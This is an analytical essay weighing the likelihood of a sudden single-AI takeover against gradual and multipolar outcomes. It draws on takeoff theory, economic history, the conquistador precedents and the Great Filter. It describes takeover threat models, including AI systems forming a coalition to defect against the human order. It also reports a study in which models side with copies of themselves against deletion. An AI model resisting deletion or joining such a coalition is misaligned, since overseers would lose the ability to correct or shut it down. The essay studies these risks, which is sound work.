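# How likely is a sudden takeover by one AI system, compared with gradual or multipolar outcomes?

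## What a sudden takeover by one AI system is, and what it is weighed against

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, and people cannot reverse it. Researchers who take the possibility seriously disagree about what it would look like. Some expect a sudden takeover in which one AI system and its copies surpass human ability and seize control within days to months. Others expect a gradual loss of control, in which AI systems take on more of the work of companies, markets and governments, and human influence shrinks over years until people can no longer regain it. A third group expects a multipolar world, in which several AI systems or AI-equipped groups have comparable power and none can dominate the rest. Such a world could go well or badly for humans.

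How likely each outcome looks depends a good deal on how it is defined, and definitions in the literature are inconsistent. "Slow takeoff", for instance, has at least two incompatible meanings.

### Good's argument and what it leaves out

The worry is about as old as electronic computing. In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments; Muehlhauser, 2012).

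The mechanism came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could design a better one still, and this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good wanted people to build such a machine soon, and a collection of his quotations on organism.earth includes the line that human survival depends on building one early.

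Good's argument gives a reason to expect a series of better and better machines, but no reason to expect each redesign to take less time than the one before. Two hypothetical cases are both compatible with his premises. In each, the first redesign takes twelve months. If every later redesign takes half as long as the one before, the whole endless series fits inside twenty-four months. If every later redesign takes one and a half times as long as the one before, because the easy improvements run out, ten redesigns take more than a century.

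The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience. According to a review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), Bostrom sets the rate at which intelligence grows equal to "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. At what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system replaces its developers as the main source of that effort, and from then on every gain in its ability adds to optimization power. It is an open question whether recalcitrance would grow faster than optimization power.

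The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, thinks AI will spend little time at human level. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites the advantages of being software. Engineers can redesign and update an AI that is already in use, and they can sometimes give it ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain. This is a fair reason to doubt that AI would stall at human level for long, but it isn't enough to estimate the time in days or months.

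### Takeoff, decisive advantage and singleton

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries, as the research group AI Impacts reports in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*.

Whoever leads during a takeoff might gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead in capability large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chooses. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. An estimate of how often one system *could* take over therefore overstates how often one *does*. An AI could also do permanent harm with far less than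 a decisive strategic advantage, for example through an attack that destroyed both civilization and itself. Such an attack would not be a takeover, because it would leave nobody in control.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic full of people pursuing their own aims. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no central office, in which every advanced culture converges on the same values. He thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating life will eventually form a singleton, but this is not a forecast of sudden takeover by an AI, because it also covers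 slow political unification and good outcomes.

Bostrom's list includes a human mind copied into a computer and then enhanced until it is superintelligent. This would require whole-brain emulation, which is software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. The resulting mind is called an emulation, or "em". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides the work into recording a brain's activity, reconstructing its structure and building the computational model. Brain-inspired AI, or neuromorphic AI, uses principles from brains without copying a particular brain.

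### Four outcomes on two axes

Speed and concentration give a grid with four cells. "Fast" here means a takeoff of days to months, and "slow" means years or longer.

| | One dominant system | Many comparable systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | One laboratory's AI improves itself for a few weeks and then overpowers everyone | Several companies' AIs become superintelligent in the same few months and divide the economy |
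| **Slow takeoff** | One AI compounds a modest lead over several years until no rival can resist it | AI systems gradually replace human managers, traders and officials across society |

The top left cell is the scenario most readers take away from *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom argues that a single AI project might get far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals worldwide, whatever those goals are.

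The AI researcher Andrew Critch's "flash economy" is an example of the top right. A breakthrough makes highly autonomous AI possible, and several systems become superintelligent over a few months. That is unprecedentedly fast, but slow enough for the new capabilities to spread between them. To avoid fighting, the systems agree to split the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors. Production soars, and the first year seems wonderful. By the second year, people depend completely on the machine economy and can no longer oppose it. Eventually it uses up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water.

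The bottom-left case comes from *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), which argued that a single project could come to dominate even without a sudden jump in capability. A "soft" takeoff is roughly the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. In this scenario, many AI systems work across the economy, each with some incentive to behave. Then one of them buys more hardware and puts more into improving itself, which helps it do more research, and it pulls ahead of the others. Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of the argument, about how easily a leader keeps its lead, but still considers the outcome possible.

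The outcomes in the bottom right cell have no identifiable moment of failure. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, imagines societies handing important jobs to AI systems with measurable targets, such as reducing *reported* crime. The systems meet their targets, but the targets drift away from what people wanted, and competition keeps anyone from opting out. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a related "accumulative" path, on which many smaller AI-caused disruptions weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. This differs slightly from a gradual loss of control, because a collapse need not leave AI systems in charge of anything. Kasirzadeh also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who considers an existential catastrophe to be by nature "a single decisive event". That definition would exclude the bottom right cell before anyone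 had estimated its probability, which seems like a good reason not to use it here.

### How separate the axes are

*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page, tabulates the positions of five writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, expects an intelligence explosion, a sudden jump by one project and a decisive advantage for that project. Christiano expects the explosion but rejects the other two. Kokotajlo is listed as expecting the explosion and the decisive advantage without the jump. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither a jump nor a dominant project. So someone can believe in an intelligence explosion without expecting a single winner. Yudkowsky treats "local versus distributed" explosions as a separate question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and co-authors call this the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence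 will shape the future (a unipolar outcome) or several will.

These axes are separate but almost certainly correlated. The faster capabilities rise, the less time rivals have to copy, steal or rediscover what the leader has found. According to a remark on the wiki page, dominance without a jump also looks unstable, because a project with a decisive advantage could probably produce a jump soon afterwards.

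Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, a 60% chance that one system dominates if takeoff is fast, and a 20% chance that one dominates if it is slow. The chance of a fast takeoff with one dominant system is then 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. The overall chance of one dominant system is 32%, so someone who treated takeoff speed and dominance as independent would multiply 30% by 32% and get just under 10%, about half the right answer. Even the 18% is only the chance that one system is in a position to take over, and that system might instead do what its developers want.

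### When copies count as one system

Developers can run thousands of copies of one AI model at once, so "one system" needs a rule for counting systems. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with the example of a household that asks an AI agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out many small, cheap AIs to probe the neighborhood's routers. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been piggybacking on a defense contractor's. A counting rule would have to specify whether the original agent and its copies are one actor or eighteen.

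Arbel and colleagues identify a single AI system by looking for a stable entity with a distinct, coherent set of goals. Hardware is a poor guide because one conversation can move between chips on different continents, and so is the model, because its copies may share identical goals or have conflicting ones. Their purpose is legal, since a penalty can deter only if it falls on the AI that misbehaved. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on which processes in a language model belong to the same mind, also cites coherence of desires or values as an important test when asking which AI systems might matter morally.

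By the same test, copies of an AI count as one system in a takeover if they pursue the same goals and act together. Ten thousand copies that each serve a different customer, and would not cover for one another, count as separate systems.

Whether copies would act together is partly an empirical question. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that model variants protect whichever attribute they identify with, which may be one that many copies share, such as the parameters or an objective. In one of its scenarios, a maintainer proposes to delete a deployment and give its work to either an identical deployment elsewhere or an unrelated model. Both can do the job equally well, so any preference must come from something other than the task. A model that regards its copies as itself has at least one motive for siding with them. However, behavior in a written scenario is weak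 evidence about behavior in a real conflict.

Estimates of how likely one AI system is to take over can depend heavily on what counts as one system. Suppose three companies, each with one model, supply most of the world's AI. Dominance by a single system will seem far-fetched to someone who counts each of the millions of running copies separately, and more plausible to someone who counts only the three models.

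In the discussion under his review, Kokotajlo describes powerful AI systems deciding that the time has come to defect and forming a coalition against the human order, much as plotters launch a coup. If the coalition held, it could be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. It still belongs in the "many" column, because separately built systems with different goals have to strike a bargain, and bargains can fail in ways that a shared goal does not.

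### When people direct the takeover

A small group of humans might use AI to seize power. *AI-enabled coups*, the authors' summary of a report on this risk, says the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that established democracies are also at risk. Even dictators today need the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants, but they would no longer need it if AI systems could do those jobs well enough.

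If a group seizes power using an AI that obeys it, the event is a human coup. A coup produces one dominant power, possibly very quickly, but people stay in control, so it needs a separate probability. If the group only believes it is in command, the event is an AI takeover with human figureheads. Kokotajlo has this second case in mind when he writes about a corporation gaining control of the US government through lobbying and "some skullduggery". He usually imagines that AIs the corporation built or bought have already taken over the corporation. The practical test is whether the people at the top could still change the AI's goals or switch it off. The two cases might look identical from outside early on, and an estimate is hard to use if it's unclear which one it covers.

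### What "sudden" measures

Christiano proposed defining slow takeoff by the growth of world output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Most takeoffs that meet this definition would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale, so two people can agree about the future and still disagree about whether to call it "slow".

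The test compares growth with earlier growth, so an economic change that took a thousand years can count as faster than "slow". AI Impacts applied a general version of the test to history, looking for any doubling of world output that was not preceded by a doubling over a period up to four times as long. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

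At the other end, *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labor and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. If human output stays constant, the economy grows by about 2% in the first of the five years ending with that doubling, then by 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Output rises by 98% over the four years before the one-year doubling, just short of the doubling that Christiano's definition of slow requires. People living through it would see the economy go from ordinary growth to doubling annually within five years.

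Calendar time is the better measure of "sudden" because what matters is whether people have time to respond, and legislatures, courts and treaty negotiations don't speed up when the economy does. Economic doublings are better for comparing AI with earlier transitions, and they may also be closer to what decides a contest between rivals. Kokotajlo conjectures that the lead needed for a decisive advantage shrinks as progress accelerates, so that while a thirty-year lead was enough during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between four months and three years might be enough in a soft takeoff.

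The time to takeover is measured from when the system passes human ability across the skills a takeover would need. That point is blurry. MIRI expects weaker AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, so a system may surpass every human at one task years before it is competent at another. A coup that AI systems launch ten years after passing that point isn't sudden in this sense, even if it is over in an afternoon, because people had ten years to act.

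### Why the weighting matters

People who put most of the probability on the top left cell will want safety work finished before the first system passes human ability, since there may be no second attempt. Those who put it on the bottom right expect more time but fewer warnings, and will care more about law, ownership and which decisions people keep for themselves. Kasirzadeh argues that AI governance has to change if accumulative risks are real.

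The probabilities assigned to these outcomes also affect which research to encourage. Bostrom's "principle of differential technological development" is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, and to speed up those that reduce it. Brundage remarks that this is hard to disagree with but gives little guidance on which technologies belong in each group. Whole-brain emulation is one example. Bostrom examined how it fits into the overall risk and reached no strong conclusion. Good believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. If that is even partly right, the scanning and modeling that emulation needs could also give AI developers ideas for brain-inspired AI. How worrying this is depends on whether the most likely danger is a single system arriving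 before people are ready for it, or a long contest among many systems in which human minds running as software might be able to compete.

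## Setting a starting probability from economic and evolutionary history

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a sudden takeover by collecting past events that resemble the arrival of human-level AI, looking at how often one party ended up dominating the others, and only then adjusting for whatever is special about AI. Psychologists call this taking the outside view, and on everyday tasks it often gives better predictions than careful thought about the case at hand. Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students answered "one day before".

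In Filan's interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Grace, who runs AI Impacts, gives another reason to look beyond AI. Many arguments about AI rest on general claims that can be checked against other cases. Chess programs, for example, took about fifty years to get from amateur to superhuman play, which is evidence against the claim that machines pass quickly from below human level to above it.

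### Growth eras and the next doubling time

The best-known attempt, Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), covers two million years of economic history. It starts from estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody measured output in ancient times, but De Long could infer it from population because people lived close to subsistence for most of history. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer population estimates and ended up with 54 data points.

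He then treated history as a sequence of growth modes. Each mode has a constant doubling time and starts to dominate when its output overtakes that of the slower mode before it. In the simplest version, world output is the sum of the modes' outputs. In the version Hanson prefers, two modes with outputs x and y combine as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which is the plain sum when a is 1. The switch between modes is abrupt when a is large and very gradual when a is near zero. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. Hanson's explanation is that farming competed with foraging for land and labor, whereas farming and industry helped each other grow.

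| Era | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, preferred model | Speed-up over the previous mode, preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 150-fold (over the growth of animal brains) |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | about 145-fold |

In the preferred model, the world economy is partway through a long transition, and industry does not overtake the older mode until 2020. The world economy has never doubled every 6.3 years.

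Hanson forecasts the next era by assuming that its speed-up will resemble one of the earlier ones. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives new doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The plain sum gives a far wider range, from under three weeks to four years, because it needs an extra mode between farming and modern industry. That mode has a 58-year doubling time, and the speed-ups on either side of it are small. The narrow range therefore depends heavily on the choice of formula, and the preferred model's total squared error is only 8.5% lower than the plain sum's.

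Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted from data ending in 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred model predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the arrival of industry forty years too late. But industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so this tests how well the models extend an era that has already begun, which is easier than foreseeing a new one.

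In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a popular article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson put the next doubling time of world output at a week to a month. But he started from a doubling time of fifteen years, and the 60- to 250-fold speed-ups he cites would shorten that to between three weeks and three months. Any of these figures would count as a fast takeoff. However, world output is a total over everyone, so it can't show whether one system or thousands of them produced the growth.

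### Who gained from earlier transitions

In *Outside View of Singularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that early adopters of a new growth mode gain an advantage, but he thinks this advantage has shrunk with each transition. Life as we know it seems to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe gained more relative to outsiders.

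He suggests several reasons. Fewer generations now fit into each doubling time, so a temporary advantage compounds over fewer generations. People can copy each other's insights, whereas lineages that can't share information spread an insight mainly by displacing their competitors. Trading partners also depend on each other, which makes it harder for one to displace the rest. He concludes that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, and nothing like an AI in a basement taking over the world.

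In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), a collection of posts mostly from 2008, Hanson gives Douglas Engelbart's team as an example of a small group that might have raced ahead. In the 1960s, the team developed the computer mouse and a working hypertext system, and explicitly planned to use each improved tool to build better ones. By Hanson's account, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argues that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky puts more weight on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability, which he thinks explains why human brains took over and Engelbart's team didn't.

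A reader of Hanson's blog post objected that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret, while an AI's owner can keep its code on a private server. The objection seems serious because two of Hanson's three reasons depend on ideas or goods passing between competitors.

Western Europe's gains over outsiders are also less reassuring than Britain's modest gains over its neighbors. *Culture and the Great Escape* points out that, on a scale of a million years, England industrialized only 0.02% earlier than China. But that is still two centuries, during which European states built empires. It amounts to about three doublings at the 58-year doubling time, or thirteen at the 15-year one.

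### How long a lead has to last

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a group produces 1% of world output and finds a way to double its output every month while the rest of the world nearly stands still. To match everyone else combined, it has to grow 99-fold, which takes about 6.6 doublings (2^6.6 is roughly 99), or under seven months. After another 6.6 doublings, it produces 99% of world output.

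Now suppose that everyone else learns the method some months later and also starts doubling monthly. From then on the shares stay fixed.

| Months before the others catch on | Share of world output the group keeps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 98% |

Fast growth therefore leads to one winner only if rivals do not share in it. A group with a three-month lead becomes a rich minority, while one with a year's lead owns nearly everything. If growth doubled every fifteen years instead, the same group would need 99 years of exclusive growth to reach parity with the rest of the world, and Britain's neighbors copied its methods sooner than that. Hanson's evidence that industrial growth spread widely comes from an era in which rivals had decades to respond, so it does not show whether AI developers would learn from each other within three months or twelve.

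### Sudden jumps in single technologies

A group could also get ahead through one large technical jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in the history of technology and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. A new record of 800 would represent a hundred years of progress made in five, which is a 95-year jump. The investigation called jumps of more than a hundred years "large", and called them "robust" if they clearly broke with a well-established trend.

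Across 38 trends, researchers found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events and affected 12 of the trends, or 32%. Nuclear weapons brought about seven thousand years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. The best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition when the neural network AlexNet arrived in 2012.

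The 32% is too high as a rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of the 50 technologies on a different list. Its author guesses that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' test, which makes 4 in 50, and suspects that even this is too many. These rates also cover a technology's whole recorded history. AI Impacts' trends averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years of trend, or roughly a 1% chance in any given decade.

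That 1% is awkward to apply to AI, because a century of progress means much more in a fast-moving field than in bridge building. A ten-year jump in AI might be plenty for a takeover, and 53% of the trends had at least one jump of that size. The type of trend also matters, since large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but in none of the 6 that tracked how well a product did its main job. Six trends is a small sample, but the ability to take over the world is surely closer to overall performance than to a single feature.

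Even an enormous jump may not be enough to dominate. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not take over the world.

### Small forces that conquered large societies

Kokotajlo argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that a takeover needs much less than a seven-thousand-year jump. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and had defeated the Aztec empire two years later. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had around a thousand men, yet between 1506 and 1513 he carried out a Portuguese plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. His opponents also had gunpowder, sometimes more than he did.

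All of them relied on local allies. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Kokotajlo attributes the invaders' success to a modest advantage in technology and to experience with this kind of conquest, which helped them judge whom to befriend and when they could get away with breaking their word. By analogy, an AI might win by advising one human faction against another, without ever having more power than the rest of the world combined.

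The main objection is disease. A reader replied that Old World infections, above all smallpox, had wrecked American societies, and that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century because Africans had immunity. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading several histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed. Afonso is his best answer, since plague played no part in that campaign, but Afonso also had the most limited aim, which was to hold ports rather than rule empires.

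These cases refute the idea that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else. They are much less useful for estimating how often a small force wins, because Kokotajlo chose famous successes. The conquests also took years, and Spain needed four decades to complete its control of Peru. The conquerors did not act as a single agent, either. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought each other.

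The conquests fit Hanson's account of industry surprisingly well. In both, an advantage spread among Europeans who were in regular contact, and people outside that circle suffered the heaviest losses. The worrying possibility is that AI systems will share what they learn with each other and humans will be the outsiders.

### Whether the comparison decides the answer

Yudkowsky rejects this method, which he calls "reference class tennis". One writer on the forum Less Wrong dismissed the expectation of an intelligence explosion by comparing it to past beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. Hanson compared an intelligence explosion to the arrival of farming and industry, and predicted a faster-growing economy with many winners. If Yudkowsky had to choose, he would compare it to the origin of life and to the appearance of human minds that design things on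 purpose. Someone who had expected life or human intelligence to continue earlier trends would have been badly wrong.

He argues that the outside view works for student essays because the next essay resembles past ones about as closely as they resemble each other, whereas self-improving AI has no similar set of past cases. He also thinks a trend can't be trusted once its causes change. Human engineers produced the steady improvement in computer chips, so if minds running a million times faster replaced them, a forecaster should expect progress to speed up, even without knowing by how much.

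Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection. He objected that "intelligence" and "self-improving" are abstractions with little track record, while economists have tested theirs on many events. Preferring tested abstractions is reasonable, but it favors the comparison with the most data, which may not be the closest one.

Human evolution is a good precedent for AI systems displacing humans, but a weak one for a single AI doing so within months. Humans gained control over all other species, which could neither copy human intelligence nor bargain with humans. By Hanson's own reasoning, an early lead should matter most under those conditions. But the winner was a species whose millions of members fought and traded with each other, and gaining control took them around two million years.

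In 2008 Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and he understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Most of that gap could come from the choice of comparison. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the economic comparison implies a 1% chance of a sudden single winner and the evolutionary one implies 50%. Weighting them 80% and 20% gives a starting probability of about 11%. Cutting the weight on evolution to 5% lowers it to 3.5%, while doubling the economic figure to 2% adds less than one percentage point.

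### Few cases and flexible eras

There have been two major economic transitions, farming and industry, or three if the rise of foraging humans counts. Neither farming nor industry put one actor in charge of the world, but that is weak evidence. If each transition had a 30% chance of producing a single winner, there would still be a 49% chance that neither did.

Economists chose the eras after seeing the data. Hanson admits that the mode with the 58-year doubling time is hard to interpret and seems to serve only to smooth the fit. Roodman (2020) modeled growth since 10,000 BC as one continuously accelerating process with random shocks and no separate eras, and most of the historical data fell close to the middle of the range the model predicted. The model fits the surge of the nineteenth century and the steady growth of recent decades less well. Continuous acceleration has also forecast poorly.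 A 1960 paper in *Science* extrapolated population growth to infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, but population growth has slowed since the 1960s. Even within an era, growth may not be steadily exponential, since Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found that productivity tends to rise by constant amounts, not constant percentages.

The oldest figures are the least reliable. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for What We Owe the Future, describes the method behind all six main population datasets as "educated guess-work". Hanson had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. In reply to Yudkowsky, he put the chance that the sequence of growth modes wouldn't continue at between a quarter and a half.

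## Adjusting for the absence of visible alien civilizations

Economic history and evolution supply only a few precedents, all from one planet, but astronomers can look at a much larger sample. The observable universe contains about 10^22 stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun, and none shows signs that anyone has settled there or rebuilt its surroundings. Some writers suspect this is because advanced AI destroys the civilizations that build it. But an AI that replaced its makers could spread through space just as visibly as they could have, so the absence of visible civilizations is poor evidence for AI takeover and may even count against it.

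### A chain of improbable steps

A star system has to pass through many stages before anyone sets out from it to settle other stars. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, lists some of them: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multi-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, the present human stage, and finally an explosive colonization of space. If p1 is the chance of completing the first step, p2 the chance of completing the second once the first is done, and so on, then the chance P that one star system gets all the way is

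P = p1 × p2 × … × pn

If P is the probability that a given star gives rise to a civilization that visibly colonizes space, the expected number of such civilizations among 10^22 stars is 10^22 × P. Nobody has seen one, so P is unlikely to be much larger than 10^-22. Hanson calls the combined difficulty of the steps from lifeless matter to such a civilization the great filter. Biologists, astronomers and social scientists have plausible accounts of why particular steps are fairly easy, but multiplying the probabilities these accounts imply gives far too many civilizations, so at least one account must be wrong.

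*The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) describes one combination of factors that Hanson proposed, consisting of nine hard biological steps, the chance of starting with the right star and planet, and the chance that a civilization doesn't destroy itself. If each of these eleven factors is 1%, their product is 10^-22. A biological step has roughly a 1% chance if it takes 30 billion years on average and only 0.3 billion are available.

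The time a step took on Earth is a poor guide to how hard it was. Hanson gives the example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average, the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so nearly every attempt fails. In the rare attempts that succeed, the two easy locks take about their usual time, while the other three take an average of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. The hardest lock is a thousand times harder than the second-easiest but takes only about three times as long. In the same way, on every planet that produces astronomers, the hard steps will have happened reasonably quickly.

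The filter is early if the least likely steps are behind humanity, and late if they are still ahead, in which case the outlook is bleak. If a tenth of the filter remains, measured in powers of ten, humanity's chance of ever expanding into space is 10^-2.2, or about 0.6%. Wilman and colleagues recount that Bostrom therefore hoped probes would find Mars lifeless. Independent life on a neighboring planet would suggest that the early steps are easy, which would leave more of the filter for later.

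Hanson thought in 1998 that most of the filter probably lay in biological evolution. The evolution of complex cells is the most popular candidate. All plants, animals and fungi descend from one common ancestor with such cells, and the oldest fossils of complex cells date from about 600 million years after oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere. But some biologists question whether the step was so improbable, and nobody can measure its probability with only one inhabited planet to study.

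### Why a takeover would still be visible

Hanson's original essay included machine intelligences among the likely colonists, since tiny self-reproducing machines would travel between stars much more easily than people. Grace applied this to AI risk in *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* (2010). A catastrophe can account for part of the filter only if it also prevents colonization. Superintelligent AI would presumably be better at colonizing than humans are, so it would not explain the filter even if it killed everyone. The same is true of uploaded minds that outgrow humanity, which matters for Hanson's verdict on emulation.

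In *Beware Future Filters*, Hanson credited Grace with the point and wrote that "we'd see the paperclips out there", referring to a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. After removing such cases from a list of existential risks, he was left with nuclear war, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, slowly spreading self-replicating machines, hostile aliens and a totalitarian government that ends growth. None of these seemed likely to him, so either almost the whole filter is in the past, or one of these risks, or something not on the list, is far worse than it looks.

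In *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012; "UFAI" means unfriendly AI), Gregory Lewis argued that two common beliefs are in tension, namely that the filter is late and that AI is the main danger. If the filter is late, many civilizations reached the human stage and then produced nothing visible, so expanding AI cannot be what usually happened to them. If AI is the main danger, civilizations at the human stage should produce expanding AI quite often. Since none is visible, few civilizations can have reached that stage, and the filter must be early.

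The absence of visible alien civilizations raises the probability of silent ruin, meaning an end or a permanent halt that leaves nothing spreading through space. It does not much raise the probability of AI takeover, and may lower it, because silent ruin and takeover are competing outcomes. Lewis thought the evidence should substantially reduce AI's share of existential risk, but allowed that AI could still be very dangerous. For example, intelligent life might be almost impossibly rare and still have only a one-in-ten chance of surviving an intelligence explosion.

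Miller (2019), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, concludes from this conflict that convincing evidence for both dangers should possibly make people more optimistic than convincing evidence for only one. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity, a 10% chance that a late filter will, and an 80% chance that neither will. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that people judge such arguments perfectly, and that otherwise each argument convinces them or not at random. If only the AI argument convinces them, their chance of doom is 43%. If both arguments do, they can't be judging perfectly, since at most one danger is real, so the chance returns to 20%.

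### Two possible worlds

This example uses made-up numbers to combine the three claims. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the filter is early and a 50% chance that it is late.

In the early-filter world, civilizations like humanity are extremely rare. One that does exist has a 10% chance of AI takeover, a 5% chance of silent ruin and an 85% chance that its people, or successors they chose, expand into space. In the late-filter world, such civilizations are common but none of them has expanded, so silent ruin is nearly certain and the chance of takeover is close to zero. The totals are:

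- AI takeover: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0% = 5%
- Silent ruin: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 100% = 52.5%

Considering only the early-filter world would give a 10% chance of takeover and a 5% chance of silent ruin. Including the late-filter world halves the chance of takeover and makes silent ruin more than ten times as likely. Takeover becomes less likely only because something else may ruin humanity first, not because AI is any safer.

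A 50% chance of a late filter is probably too high. It would be reasonable if an empty sky were very surprising, but in 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that it isn't. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* reports their suggestion that scientists' uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 powers of ten. Averages hide this kind of uncertainty. If the rate at which life begins is equally likely to be one in ten suitable planets or one in 10^40, the average is about one in twenty. That average suggests a crowded universe, even though there is a 50% chance that Earth is alone.

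The adjustment is much smaller if the same example starts from more cautious probabilities. Suppose that, before looking at the sky, a forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that civilizations are rare, a 10% chance that they are common and usually expand, and a 5% chance that they are common and always fall silent. The empty sky rules out the second case. The probability of the first case, the early-filter world, rises to 85/90, or 94.4%, and that of the third, the late-filter world, rises to 5.6%. The chance of takeover falls only from 10% to 9.4%, while the chance of silent ruin about doubles, to 10.3%.

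Both versions assume that expansion is physically possible. Hanson also considers that travel between stars may be effectively impossible, even for advanced machines. Civilizations would then stay in their home star systems whether or not AI had taken over, so an empty sky would be no evidence about takeover.

### Weighing worlds by their observers

The late-filter world contains many more civilizations like humanity, so being in such a civilization may be evidence for that world. If it is, this could outweigh all the considerations so far.

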